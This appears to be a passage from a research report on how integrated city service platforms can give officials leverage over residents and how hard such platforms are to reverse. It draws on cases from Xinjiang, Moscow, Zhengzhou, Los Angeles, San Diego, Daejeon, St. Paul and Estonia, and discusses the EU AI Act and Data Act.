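An office that no longer needs anyone's consent still needs a way to put pressure on residents. Joining a city's services could provide one in two ways. The office can use data from one service to single out a person through another, as when police visit a flat because of its electricity use. It can also withhold one service to change how someone behaves elsewhere, as when a city cuts off the water to a house because the people living there hold parties.

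Strictly speaking, only withholding something from people gives leverage over them, because singling them out takes nothing away. But the two often work together. Police can't credibly threaten to detain a protester on the way to work unless they can find that protester among millions of commuters.

Governments put pressure on people long before they had computers, so a case of abuse that involves a joined system doesn't show that joining the services mattered. Joining them mattered if it made the pressure possible, or made it cheaper or faster than it would have been with telephones and paper files.

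### Electricity use as grounds for suspicion

The most detailed evidence of marking residents as suspicious comes from Xinjiang, a region in north-west China. By 2019, the authorities there were holding up to a million Uyghurs and other Muslims in "political education" camps. Police in the region used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which pooled data about residents and alerted officials to people it classed as suspicious. *China's Algorithms of Repression*, a 2019 Human Rights Watch report, describes the app officials used to receive and answer the alerts.

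The researchers downloaded a copy of the app in early 2018, when it was openly available online. In the Human Rights Watch interview *China's 'Big Brother' App*, senior China researcher Maya Wang explains how they checked that it was genuine. They compared its digital certificate, which works as a developer's signature, with that of an app on a Chinese government website. The certificates matched, and the developer was a subsidiary of the state-owned military contractor that built IJOP.

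Cure53, a security company in Berlin, then helped them reverse engineer the app. They had no password and chose not to connect to IJOP's servers, so they rebuilt many of the app's screens from its code and read the code itself where a screen would not load. This method can show what tasks officials could receive, but not how often they received them or how the central system picked its targets.

IJOP linked its records to each resident's national identity number. The records included the movements of phones, vehicles and ID cards, as well as parcel deliveries and visits to petrol stations, where drivers have had to swipe an ID card since July 2016. If the person buying petrol was not the car's registered owner, an official got an alert and had to find out why.

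The official handled unusual electricity use in much the same way. They received the dates of the unusual use and the meter reading, then chose an explanation from a menu. The innocent explanations included new appliances, building work and being a farmer. Other entries covered tools with no reasonable domestic use and people who could give no explanation. The official then decided whether the police should investigate in depth.

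None of this requires advanced AI. Human Rights Watch found that much of the system seemed to follow simple "if a, then b" rules, though the central system might have done something more sophisticated. The connection between organisations mattered more. The meter readings already existed and the police already had officers to send, but connecting the two let officials treat a high reading as a reason for suspicion anywhere in the region.

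When the system recognised certain people at a checkpoint, officers had instructions to collect information from them, hold them for questioning or arrest them immediately. A man the report calls Alim set off an alarm at the entrance to a shopping mall about a week after his release from detention, and police advised him to keep away from public places. Human Rights Watch also reports that the authorities sent some of the people IJOP flagged to the camps. However, the former residents it quotes got into trouble over phones, SIM cards and ID checks. None of them describes an arrest that began with a meter reading, so it is unclear how common such arrests were.

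IJOP is a regional policing system, not a municipal service platform. The police run it, and the government built it for a campaign against a particular population, so it isn't evidence that platforms for traffic and ambulances tend to become something similar. But it does show that police can single people out using only a copy of a utility's meter readings. A platform that receives such a copy isn't harmless just because it can't send commands back to cut off the power.

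The mass detentions would probably have happened without IJOP, since they followed from a political decision, but IJOP gave officials far more leads than they could have found by knocking on doors. The authorities had been sending officials to visit and watch families since 2014, two years before the app's first version, and eventually sent 200,000. Wang calls the system "crude and labor-intensive", and one official complained that colleagues' eyes were red from the work. Needing so many workers in principle creates many chances for someone to refuse, but the app scored officials on their performance, and the authorities also detained officials they considered disloyal.

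### A gentler use of the same link

Hangzhou's alerts also use electricity meter data to prompt a visit, in this case to older people who live alone. The two systems differ in which residents they list and who visits them.

| | Hangzhou | Xinjiang |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers an alert | A sharp drop in electricity use | Use that the system classes as unusual |
| Whose use the system monitors | More than 350 older people living alone | Apparently everyone in the region |
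| Who visits | A social worker | A police officer or another official |
| What the visitor has to decide | Whether the person needs help | Whether the person is suspicious |

A ban on sharing electricity data would stop both uses. A narrower rule could allow the first use only for people who have signed up, with alerts going only to social workers. Lin and Wang don't report whether Hangzhou's pensioners agreed to the monitoring, or whether anything prevents another department from using their readings.

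Hangzhou could also get much of the benefit without the link by phoning each of 350 people every day. At five minutes a call, this would take about 29 hours of work a day, or roughly four staff. The alerts are cheaper and can pick up a fall that happens an hour after the call, but the money saved is modest. In Xinjiang, by contrast, the link made it practical to keep a daily watch on every household, which nobody could do by telephone.

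### Cameras in the Moscow metro

Moscow's cameras are closer to a city platform, because the city's information technology department runs the network and supplies footage to the police. (Police elsewhere have also used municipal equipment, such as San Diego's streetlights.) Moscow began connecting cameras to facial recognition in 2017. By 2022 it had more than 220,000 cameras, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). The judgment describes live facial recognition on every camera by September 2020, but *Surveillance of the population*, from the European Union's asylum agency, gives a later estimate that only a third of about 230,000 cameras had it.

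The judgment concerns Nikolay Glukhin, who rode the metro in August 2019 with a life-size cardboard figure of an arrested activist. Police found pictures of him on the messaging service Telegram and identified him in less than two days. A few days later they arrested him at a metro station. A Moscow court fined him 20,000 roubles (about 283 euros) for protesting with a "quickly (de)assembled object" without notifying the authorities.

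The police reports did not explain how officers had identified him, and Russian law did not require a record of facial recognition searches. The European judges inferred that police had used facial recognition, partly because nobody offered another explanation for how quickly they identified him and the government did not deny using it. They ruled that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression. The missing record is also a problem, because a person who can't prove that a search took place will struggle to challenge it.

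Glukhin's arrest was one of many. Reuters' *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech*, a March 2023 investigation, reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and found that the cameras played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. Most of those arrests followed demonstrations in 2021. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, police also began detaining people before they could protest. OVD-Info, a Russian human rights group, counted at least 141 such detentions that year. Reuters' *Preventive detentions using facial recognition in 2022* shows that 80 of them took place on two public holidays.

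The metro photographs passengers at the gates, and software compares their faces with a database. Reuters interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in metro stations, and all but one understood from the officers that facial recognition had flagged them. Police arrived within seconds or minutes and held them for between ten minutes and 18 hours. The police charged none of them, but at least 12 signed a paper before leaving, either promising not to protest or acknowledging a warning. A man in plain clothes advised Andrey Chernyshov, a bank employee who had held up an anti-war poster, to avoid demonstrations because he had a young child.

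The system also makes it harder for officers to refuse to carry out improper detentions, because officers who don't know the reason for a detention can't tell whether it is improper. A journalist told the International Press Institute that the officers who stopped him did not know why they were detaining him, only that the metro's system had flagged him. His news outlet later traced the photo in the system to its own Telegram post about an earlier detention, after he had covered an anti-war demonstration.

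OVD-Info's *How the Russian state uses cameras against protesters* (2022) reports that before the cameras, Moscow's police sometimes detained people days or weeks after a protest, but mostly journalists, public figures and prominent activists whom they knew by sight. In 2018, OVD-Info usually found one or two such detentions per event and never more than about ten. It found 363 after a single day of rallies for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny on 21 April 2021. Police in Moscow made few arrests that day and came to people's homes afterwards, including a student's dormitory room.

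Cameras don't explain the whole increase. OVD-Info also points to police monitoring of social networks, and police in Khabarovsk, in Russia's far east, had made 121 after-the-fact detentions during protests there in 2020. The cameras also didn't lead to punishment for everyone they filmed. Moscow's courts received more than 180 cases in the week after the April rally, equal to about 3% of the official attendance of 6,000. These figures don't measure how many people stayed home out of fear, which national studies of protest are better suited to estimate.

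Russian police can still frighten people without any technology. On the evening of 7 November 2026, ten police vans arrived at a park in central Moscow and officers took away 150 to 200 people, most of them young, according to Meduza's *Moscow police call a weekend sweep of hundreds of young people* (2026). Witnesses said police were rounding up "anyone and everyone", and detainees reported beatings and pressure to sign army contracts. A sweep like that takes many officers and antagonises families who had no quarrel with the government, whereas facial recognition lets a couple of officers remove one critic from a crowd of commuters. The technology makes repression more selective, and an unknown person who protests alone can no longer count on being hard to find.

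Police have also extended their searches to new groups. *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription* (The Moscow Times, 2025) cites a rights group as saying that enlistment offices flag men who contest their call-up in court as if they were draft dodgers. Police detained one of the group's clients, aged 19, in the metro and took him to a conscription centre where about 20 others were reportedly in the same position. In August 2026 the interior ministry announced that police had detained about 140 foreigners in the metro for breaking migration rules, and credited the "newest technology" (Radio Azattyk, *В МВД России отчитались о задержании в московском метро 140 мигрантов*).

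The rights group advised men with pending appeals to stay off the metro. They weren't banned from it but could no longer use it safely, so marking them had nearly the same effect as withholding the service. Russia also withholds services directly. Men who don't report for military service can lose the right to drive, borrow money or sell property. In the places that now issue only electronic draft notices, a man can't leave the country once his notice appears online. The national government imposes those penalties, and they don't depend on Moscow's cameras.

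### Bus cards in Hangzhou

The pandemic gives the clearest example of cities withholding access. Chinese cities gave each resident a health code, a coloured signal on their phone that showed their risk of infection. A green code allowed free movement and a red one meant quarantine. Hangzhou linked the code to its citizen card, which residents use as a bus pass and for medical insurance and social security. The card is voluntary, but it appeals to residents mostly because it has so many uses.

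City Brain passed each person's risk level to the card. In December 2020, a member of the health-code team told Lin and Wang that people whose card showed a high risk at boarding would be unable to ride the bus. Lin and Wang do not report whether a red code affected the card's other uses, such as medical insurance.

This was not leverage in itself, because the reason for refusing the ride was a risk on the ride itself, where an infected passenger could infect the others. People had to scan their codes on public transport anyway, so a driver or guard could have checked each phone without the link. The link made the check quicker and stopped a sympathetic driver from letting a neighbour board.

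But a link of this kind cannot check whether the risk level is true, so if officials record a healthy person as a danger, the bus card will block that person too. Hangzhou's officials are not known to have done this, but officials in Zhengzhou did it with health codes a year and a half later.

### Red codes in Zhengzhou

In April 2022 four rural banks in Henan province stopped customers from withdrawing their money. Many of the customers lived in other parts of China and had deposited their money online. They planned to gather in Zhengzhou on 13 June, according to Caixin's *Red Flag in Henan’s Bogus Red Health Codes* (2022). Several told Luo (2022) that their health codes had been green when they left home and turned red when they scanned in at Zhengzhou's main station.

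An official investigation found that 1,317 customers had received red codes, according to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*. Of these, 446 had scanned a code after reaching Henan, and the other 871 were elsewhere. Some of those had scanned Zhengzhou's code from home while planning the trip. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* describes one such woman in Qingdao, whose local code also turned red a week later, and a depositor in Zhengzhou whose four relatives, all on the same household registration, got red codes along with her.

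Without the codes, the city could still have stopped many of the protesters. Zhang reports in *China officials who abused health codes to stop bank protests punished* that police removed some of them and sent them home. But police in Zhengzhou could not easily have reached the 871 people who were in other places. With the codes, two officials made the decision and three carried it out, or about 263 customers for each person involved. The red code also gave officials a medical excuse, so no officer had to explain why a bank's customer could not leave the station.

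It is less clear that the officials needed a city platform. They needed control of the health codes and a list of depositors, which a bank employee could have emailed to them. The investigators did not explain how the officials got the list. Shanghai Daily's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama* reports that some people's codes turned red only after they had arrived and officials had identified them as aggrieved depositors, which sounds more like clerical work than automatic matching. The best hint that joined records were used is that the four relatives also got red codes. Unless the relatives had accounts of their own, somebody must have combined the list with household records.

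The offices involved were joined. Feng Xianbin, one of the two people who made the decision, headed the social governance department of the city's epidemic command centre and was also a deputy head of the party commission for political and legal affairs, which oversees the police and courts. Three people carried out the decision, though any of them might have refused. They included officials responsible for social stability and for health codes, and a deputy manager of the city's big-data company.

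The scheme soon failed. Healthy people with red codes could take screenshots of them, and within days the story was national news. The codes turned green again, and Lin and Wang report that the abuse set off mass protests of its own. Feng lost his posts, and his deputy, Zhang Linlin, was demoted and given a serious warning. The other three received demerits, one of them "serious". These penalties were disciplinary, and a lawyer told Sixth Tone that legal liability remained an open question.

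The penalties may not have ended the problem. Three weeks later, more depositors found their codes had turned red, and many said the codes turned green as soon as they called the city's hotline, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022). The red codes could have resulted from a fault or a second attempt to restrict depositors.

The investigators were particularly concerned that the misuse had harmed the reputation of the health-code rules. National leaders needed people to trust the codes, so they had their own reason to want the misuse stopped. Residents might get less help against an abuse that served the national government's aims.

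### Party houses in Los Angeles

Los Angeles used water and electricity in a similar way during the pandemic, but with no sign of AI or pooled data. On 5 August 2020, the day after a fatal shooting at a mansion party, Mayor Eric Garcetti announced that the city would cut off houses that held large gatherings. Once police had confirmed a party, the Department of Water and Power could disconnect the house within 48 hours, according to NBC Los Angeles' *DWP Authorized to Cut Utilities at Party Homes, Mayor Announces* (2020).

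The city disconnected the first house, in the Hollywood Hills, two weeks later. Garcetti said it had "turned into a nightclub in the hills" despite several warnings (Associated Press, 2020). Police responded to a gathering at the second house on 24 August and posted warnings on the property. There was another gathering there the following Sunday, and the mayor authorised the shut-off two days later, according to the television station KERO.

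This is a simple case of withholding services, and the city used only a notice on a door and a utility crew. Garcetti could do it because the city owns its water and power company and the police reported party houses to his office. In a city with a private electricity company, the mayor would have had to persuade the company first. Los Angeles is good evidence that authority over several services creates leverage, and that a city can have that authority without a platform.

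Without the shut-offs, the city would have relied on fines and prosecution, which it also used. Prosecutors charged two men who had hosted two parties in less than a week, the first of which led to a warning that they might lose their power (ABC7). But a criminal case takes months, while the second house lost its utilities two days after its last party. The main advantage of the shut-offs was speed, and the city did not have to join any data to get it.

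The shut-offs were also much easier to contest than Zhengzhou's red codes. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Garcetti authorizes shut down of utility services at party house* reports that residents had a warning, knew the real reason and could call or email the city to appeal. On the day Garcetti announced the policy, a reporter questioned whether it was constitutional. But the city government that cut off the house also decided the appeal.

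A platform could reduce the labour such shut-offs require. If police reports and remotely controlled meters were on one system, an official could disconnect a house without sending a crew. But labour may not be what limits the number of shut-offs. If each one takes ten hours of staff time, including the police visits and the warning, five or six people could disconnect 1,000 houses in a year. Los Angeles had the staff for that but disconnected two houses in the first month. Garcetti announced each decision publicly and had to defend it.

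No published case seems to show a city platform cutting off a critic's water or electricity. That is some reassurance, but an official who did this would have good reason to blame a fault or an unpaid bill. Officials in Zhengzhou tried a similar false explanation on 1,317 people at once, who could compare screenshots, but a single household that lost power would have nobody to compare with.

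## Whether a city can limit, replace or switch off its platform

An official who cuts off a critic's electricity does less lasting harm if the city can later take away the official's control over it. Whether the city can do so is therefore a fair test of whether that power is entrenched. Zhengzhou's false health codes were easy to reverse because the officials responsible had superiors who wanted the scheme stopped, and turning a code green again disrupted nothing else. A city platform is harder to undo. Somebody needs the legal power to order the change, and the city has to keep its ambulances running during it. If it can't, it may have to keep a platform that nobody there wants anymore.

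### What ties a city to its supplier

A city's dependence on its supplier grows through ordinary use of the platform. The platform stores years of the city's records, and if only the supplier's software can read them properly, the city can't use them on another platform. Exporting the files solves only part of the problem, because a table of signal timings, for example, is useless without notes explaining which number refers to which lane.

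Custom code also makes a platform hard to replace. The supplier's engineers wrote the rules that connect the city's ambulances to its traffic lights, and a new supplier has to work out what those rules do, often by watching the old system run. If the platform runs on the supplier's own cloud, the city also has to run the old and new systems side by side for months and pay for both.

Lost skills may take the longest to rebuild. Once the engineers who timed the traffic lights by hand have retired, nobody at city hall can judge a rival supplier's bid or keep the junctions working while the city changes platforms.

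No city seems to have published the full cost of moving an integrated platform from one supplier to another. The nearest evidence comes from office software. In April 2022 Birmingham City Council, in England, replaced the SAP system it used for finance and staffing with one from Oracle. The council had altered the new product to fit its old ways of working, and the system could not produce reliable accounts. The council had budgeted about £19 million, but the expected cost later passed £100 million. Clerks can correct a finance system's mistakes by hand for a year, but an ambulance dispatch system's mistakes can't be handled that way. Birmingham did leave SAP, and the obstacles it faced were the cost and difficulty of the move rather than any power SAP had to forbid it.

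Some of what looks like a city's dependence on a supplier is probably just reluctance to learn a new program. In St. Paul, Minnesota, the city's technology office had spent years pressing departments to replace their old applications. After a cyberattack in July 2025, departments could no longer choose to keep them. "They're gone. Sorry," the deputy chief information officer, Mary Gleich-Matthews, told a conference, according to Route Fifty's *St. Paul officials still dealing with summer cyberattack's fallout* (2025). The city brought forward a new permit and licensing system and launched it that September.

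In Hangzhou, the best-studied case, an employee of City Brain's command centre told Lin and Wang in May 2021 that company data played only a supplementary role, so most of the records would stay if Alibaba left. This counts against strong dependence, but it rests on a single interview, and the city relies on companies for more than data. Lin and Wang's chapter also reports that specialist companies do the programming and maintain the software and hardware, so Hangzhou might keep its records but struggle to run the programs that use them.

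City Brain 3.0 uses DeepSeek-R1, China Daily reported, which shows that the city can buy from companies other than Alibaba. A language model is easy to buy elsewhere, though, because it takes in text and returns text, so one can replace another without much rebuilding. The traffic system has no such simple connection to the rest of the platform.

Alibaba would also be taking a risk if it used a Chinese city's dependence on its platform to force concessions. In April 2021, a month before that interview, China's market regulator fined the company 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its dominance in online retail. A foreign city that bought the same platform could not call on China's regulators for help.

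### Toronto, before anyone had moved in

A city can end a platform project most easily before it is built. In October 2017 Waterfront Toronto, a public corporation that the Canadian, Ontario and Toronto governments had set up to redevelop the lakeshore, chose Sidewalk Labs to plan a neighbourhood on a 12-acre site called Quayside. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed sensors across the district, adaptive traffic signals, a shared energy network and tunnels for freight and waste. The plan would have put several city services on one company's technology from the start.

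Ann Cavoukian, a former Ontario privacy commissioner, resigned as an adviser to the company in October 2018 after learning that other firms collecting data there might not have to strip out people's identities. Ontario's auditor general criticised how Waterfront Toronto had chosen its partner. In April 2019 the Canadian Civil Liberties Association went to court to stop the project.

The plan the company published that June ran to about 1,500 pages and covered up to 190 acres. Waterfront Toronto would not accept it as it stood. By the end of October 2019, Waterfront Toronto had got Sidewalk Labs to return to the original 12 acres and drop a new trust that would have overseen data from the district. Its board was due to make a final decision in June 2020.

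The board never had to vote on the project, because Sidewalk Labs withdrew on 7 May 2020, a few weeks into a pandemic that had shaken the property market. Its chief executive, Dan Doctoroff, blamed "unprecedented economic uncertainty". Opponents treated the withdrawal as their victory, and the concessions may well have made the project less attractive to the company, but nobody knows how the board would have voted.

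The episode is better evidence that a city can limit a platform than that it can switch one off. Waterfront Toronto could shrink the project because it controlled land that Sidewalk Labs wanted and had not yet signed a final agreement. In 2022 it chose conventional property developers for the site. Years of planning were lost in the change of partner, but emergency services did not depend on the system and city engineers still knew how to work without it.

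### San Diego's streetlights

San Diego had to deal with equipment already on its streetlight poles. At the end of 2016 its council approved a programme of about $30 million to install energy-saving streetlights, some with sensors. The sensors included cameras for counting cars and pedestrians, and the city hoped to use the counts to manage traffic and parking. The council did not debate police use of the footage.

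In August 2018 detectives investigating a killing realised a streetlight might have recorded it and obtained the video. By 2020 police had used the cameras in hundreds of investigations, including some connected with that year's racial justice protests. A coalition of residents' groups campaigned against the network, and in September 2020 Mayor Kevin Faulconer ordered the cameras switched off until the city had rules for surveillance.

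Local news outlets reported that the cameras shared a power supply with the streetlights, so the city could not cut power to the cameras without turning off the lights. It could end access to the footage, but the cameras stayed on. Whoever designed the streetlights probably didn't realize they were also deciding whether the city could switch off the cameras separately.

That November the council voted unanimously for an ordinance that would require its approval for surveillance technology, and for a privacy board to advise it. Talks with the city's unions helped delay final passage until 2022. The following year the police asked for 500 streetlight cameras, this time with number-plate readers. The privacy board recommended against them, but the council approved them in August 2023. The supplier was Ubicquia, which had taken over the original sensor business from General Electric's former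 lighting company.

The switch-off had lasted about three years. Elected councillors both restricted the cameras and brought them back in public votes, and a later council could remove them again, so their return isn't a sign of entrenchment. It does show that a restriction is hard to maintain, because the police can ask again after each refusal and need only one approval to get cameras on the poles.

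### Cities without a council that can refuse

The mayor of San Diego could act because the city owned the streetlights and the police chief worked for him, and the council could act because it passes the city's laws and approves its spending. The privacy board had looked most closely at the proposal but had no power to stop it.

Many cities with platforms lack even this much. Hangzhou has a people's congress, but it works under the party's leadership, and nobody in the city can overrule the party secretary. Only the secretary's superiors in the Zhejiang provincial party organisation and in Beijing can do that, and they may not object to a misuse that suits them.

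In India, the Smart Cities companies took project decisions away from councils, so a council there might have no vote on a camera network. Kochi's local bodies could still block projects that needed their land. Waterfront Toronto's leverage also came largely from land. A city that has given up its formal say over a platform might still have leverage if it controls something else the platform needs, such as poles, cable ducts, electricity or next year's budget.

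### A fire in Daejeon

Legal power to stop a platform is of little use to a city that can't function without the platform. Accidents give some idea of what a switch-off would involve. One of the largest happened on 26 September 2025 at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, a data centre that runs computer systems for South Korea's national government. The accident shows what happens when many public services share a building, although the centre is not a city platform.

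Thirteen workers were replacing lithium-ion batteries on the fifth floor when one threw sparks and started a fire. The Korea Times (2025) reported that firefighters took ten hours to contain the fire and nearly 22 to put it out. At first count, 647 systems were offline, of which 436 served the public and 211 were internal.

The fire had damaged only 96 systems. Officials shut down the other 551 as a precaution, according to Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems (Comprehensive)*. This deliberate shutdown accounted for 85% of the initial outage, but the government could not turn everything back on the next morning.

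The count later rose to 709 systems. By the 50th day, the centre had restored the 696 that were to stay in Daejeon, according to Asia Business Daily's *Full Restoration of National Information Resources Daejeon Center Systems Completed*. The last 13, which the government was moving to another centre in Daegu, took until 30 December, 95 days after the fire.

Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure* reports that the fire disrupted postal deliveries just before a major holiday and made it hard for families to book cremations. Officials lost a shared drive called G-Drive, which had no backup, and used private messaging apps for government work while email was down. Parliament then approved funding that included 343.4 billion won for disaster recovery and for gradually moving the ageing centre.

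The systems belonged to many different ministries, so one fire disabled systems that no single body controlled. A further 49 billion won will go on emergency equipment and on moving some systems to private cloud companies. The move should make the government less dependent on one building, but may make it more dependent on a few suppliers.

### An attack on St. Paul

On 25 July 2025 St. Paul's security software detected suspicious activity in accounts connected to an important backup server. The city disabled the accounts and isolated the affected machines. On 27 July it cut off remote access for most employees, and on 28 July it shut down its wider network to get the attackers out, according to the City of Saint Paul's *Cyber Incident Report* (2026). The attackers demanded a ransom, and when the city refused, they published about 43 gigabytes of files from the parks department, including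 personal details of 12,484 people.

After the cyberattack on St. Paul, residents could not pay water bills online or use the Wi-Fi in public libraries. CBS News' *St. Paul officials say city systems will start coming online* reported that emergency calls still worked. The city had to check the devices and reset the passwords of 3,500 employees before it could start to recover, and Minnesota's National Guard sent a cyber team for 17 days. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *St. Paul public internet returns, marking milestone in cyberattack response* (2025) reported that public internet access at city buildings did not return until mid-September.

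St. Paul reported that it had restored 75% of its systems by 22 October, 89 days after the attack began. That is slower than Daejeon, which had nearly all of its systems back by day 50, though a city has far fewer engineers than a national government.

Smaller places have had similar trouble since. Suisun City, California, declared a state of emergency after an attack in 2026 and took more than a month to return to regular operations, according to Jones (2026), in *Suisun City returns to regular operations weeks after disruptive malware attack*. Fort Scott, Kansas, fared better. Ransomware led the city to shut down its city hall and core network, but its public safety and industrial control systems were on separate networks and stayed up. Topping (2026), in *Fort Scott restores systems after ransomware attack*, reports that the city had restored its systems by 23 August.

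None of these cities was running an integrated platform like Hangzhou's, which may have limited the damage. St. Paul could turn off its network for weeks because people could still call an ambulance. A city that had put dispatch, traffic signals and utility controls on the same network would have faced a much worse choice on 28 July, because turning it off could have disrupted those services too.

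### What a breakdown is worth

Joining services on one platform doesn't necessarily increase their total downtime, but it can make them all fail at once. Suppose four services each fail 1% of the time. The city loses about 15 service-days a year whether they run separately or on one platform. If they fail independently, all four are down together only 0.000001% of the time. On one platform, this happens 1% of the time, and a dispatcher who has lost the ambulance system can't fall back on the police one.

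This gives leverage to anyone who can cause the breakdown and then end it. Suppose an outage costs a city $1 million a day, and the city can rebuild its systems in 60 days on its own or in 10 days with the attackers' decryption key. The key saves 50 days, so on cost alone it is worth up to $50 million to the city. Moving more services onto the platform raises the daily cost, and so raises the ransom an attacker can demand. Good backups reduce the key's value by shortening the rebuild. If the city can rebuild on its own in 15 days, the key saves only five days and is worth at most $5 million.

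Hackers would have to break in to use such leverage, but a supplier's maintenance staff already have access, and the company that runs the data centre may too. The platform's operator gains control over departments but comes to depend on a few technicians whom most residents have never heard of. An operator who wants to stay in power has a reason to keep those technicians happy.

The fragility that exposes a mayor to hackers can also protect the mayor from a court. If a judge finds that the mayor is misusing the platform and considers ordering it shut down, the mayor's lawyers can argue that doing so would disrupt ambulances. The more services depend on the platform, the stronger this argument becomes, even if nobody designed the platform for that purpose.

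A city can remedy both problems by making sure each service can run alone for a few weeks. This requires separate networks for the most dangerous equipment, tested backups, and staff who have practised working without the platform. A city that has never practised switching off its platform can't be sure it still can. Rick Schute, St. Paul's director of emergency management, told the conference that people in a crisis perform only as well as they have prepared to.

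### Estonia's separate databases

A city can share data without putting it all in one place. Estonia has done this nationally since 2001 with X-Road, a system for exchanging records between databases while each owner keeps its own.

When a police officer checks a driver's licence, the police system sends a request through a security server, a computer that handles its data exchange with other members. The server signs and encrypts the request and sends it directly to the transport authority's security server, which checks whether the police have permission to use this service. If they do, the authority's database returns the answer, and both sides keep a signed record of the exchange. A central office maintains the list of members and the rules for connecting, but the licence details never pass through it.

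The two designs leave the power to refuse in different hands.

| What happens | Central data store | Exchange such as X-Road |
|---|---|---|
| A department wants another's records | The store's operator can grant access | The department that holds the records grants access |
| Someone wants everything on one resident | The operator can run a single search | The searcher needs permission from each holder |
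| A holder suspects misuse | It has to persuade the operator | It can close its own service |
| The central operator abuses its position | It already has the records | It can cut off members but doesn't hold their records |
| One data centre burns down | Every user loses the store, unless there is a working copy | Users lose only the services that depend on that centre |

A data exchange lets the operator of each database refuse requests for its data. It also leaves a record of who consulted the data. Estonians, for example, can look up many of the times officials consulted theirs. Such evidence was missing in Nikolay Glukhin's case in Moscow, where Russian law did not require a record of facial recognition searches.

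These protections are weaker than they appear in the table. A department that receives an answer can keep a copy, and enough copies add up to a central store. Databases also depend on one another, so the loss of the population register would affect many services. The members also share some components, which can fail however the databases are arranged. In November 2017 Estonia suspended the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards because of a flaw in their chips, and people who had not updated their cards could not use them online.

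The vetoes are also only as independent as the people who hold them. Estonian law sets which bodies may see which records, and a registry can't refuse a lawful request because its director dislikes the police. If one mayor appoints and can dismiss every veto holder, an exchange mostly just adds steps for the mayor. An exchange also governs access to records and does little to limit who may command equipment, so a separate rule would have to keep the mayor's office from sending orders to the power company.

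*What AI and cyberocracy mean for democratic government* (Raieste, 2026) argues that choices like these should get the same scrutiny as legislation. Governments centralise data to save money or time, and each decision looks reasonable, but the resulting system is hard to reverse. Raieste is an executive at Nortal, which sells digital systems to governments and could benefit commercially from the advice to think hard about architecture. The advice still fits San Diego well, where the way the lamps were wired limited what the mayor could order four years later.

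### Hangzhou's ordinance

Law could set limits that a platform's design leaves out. Hangzhou's standing committee adopted an ordinance on City Brain on 27 October 2020, and the provincial standing committee approved it a month later. EHangzhou's *Hangzhou to support 'city brain' plan with legislation* (2020), an official notice from that April, described the planned law's purpose as advancing City Brain further.

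The ordinance's opening articles fit that description. Article 1 includes protecting the lawful rights of citizens and organisations among its several aims, alongside promoting the platform and modernising government. Article 4 lists principles such as integrated planning, convenience and security. Article 5 puts the platform into the city's development plans and makes the districts responsible for promoting it locally. None of these five articles gives a body outside the government the power to stop a use of the platform.

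Wang and colleagues write that the ordinance turned data sharing between departments from a choice into a legal duty. This may be its largest effect on power. Before, a bureau chief who doubted a request could refuse it because no law required the bureau to comply. The ordinance removed that veto, and the change is harder to reverse because a new mayor who wanted to return to voluntary sharing would have to get the law changed. Wang and colleagues count this stability as an advantage, and it does help anyone planning a ten-year project.

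A legal duty can still fail in practice. Qingdao's late and incomplete data shows how a bureau might comply without helping much, though resisting this way gives a bureau much less power than a right to refuse would.

Other Chinese rules cover safety and privacy. In January 2019 Hangzhou issued a standard for collecting, storing and sharing data securely, according to EHangzhou's *Hangzhou issues first regulatory standard on City Brain system* (2019). China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires government bodies to stay within their legal powers when they handle personal data. If one breaks the rules, a superior body or the data protection authorities can order it to stop. This could stop a district official who misuses data, but it offers much less protection against a policy set by senior leaders.

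### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties for these systems were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to December 2027.

A safety component is one that protects people or property, or would endanger them if it failed. Software that controls traffic lights at a junction could well qualify. A dashboard that shows the mayor how many shops are open probably would not, although it might affect who holds power more than the traffic software does.

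For systems that do qualify, the Act as adopted in 2024 requires suppliers to assess risks, test for accuracy, protect against attack and design the system to keep logs. People must be able to oversee the system, override its output and stop it. These duties help a city that wants to keep its platform reversible. A supplier that has to build in a way to stop the system can't easily sell streetlights like San Diego's, whose cameras couldn't be turned off without turning off the lights.

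But the person who can stop the system works for whoever runs it. If the mayor's office runs it, the mayor's staff can interrupt the software, and the Act gives no councillor or department head the right to do so. The Act also doesn't limit how many domains one office may direct, so an authority could comply with every technical requirement and still put traffic, water and electricity under one official.

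National regulators can order an operator or supplier to correct a system that breaks the rules or take it out of use. They can also act against a compliant system that endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. These powers let them block a system, but only if they find a breach or a danger, so they cannot step in just because one office has too much authority.

The Act treats infrastructure mainly as a safety problem. It requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use most kinds of high-risk AI, and it gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that seriously affect them, but it exempts the systems for traffic and utilities from both rules. These exemptions make sense if the main concern is an accident such as a burst pipe, but they make less sense if an official might cut off a household's water to punish it.

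Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that score people on their behaviour over time when the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life. This prohibition comes closer to addressing the problem of leverage. A city could not, for example, let software lower a resident's social score for attending protests and then use that score to move the resident down the list for a school place. But the ban does not restrict joint authority over services. If a mayor telephoned an order to cut off a critic's water, no AI would be involved, and the critic would have to rely on ordinary administrative law.

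The EU has also tried to make it easier to switch suppliers. Its Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers move their data and software elsewhere, and from January 2027 it bans most switching charges. The ban does not cover services largely custom-built for one customer. A city platform with years of local code may well be such a service, so the cities that most need to switch cheaply could still be charged for it.

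## Whether control of cities adds up to control of a country

Even if nobody could remove a mayor or switch off the mayor's platform, that mayor would still govern only one city. For city platforms to lead to extreme power concentration, control of many cities would have to give someone control of a country, and probably of more than one. Several researchers have described how AI could give a few people control of a country, but their main arguments are about armies, national governments and AI companies. Those arguments do not involve city platforms, so any role for the platforms is an inference.

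### How a few people could take control

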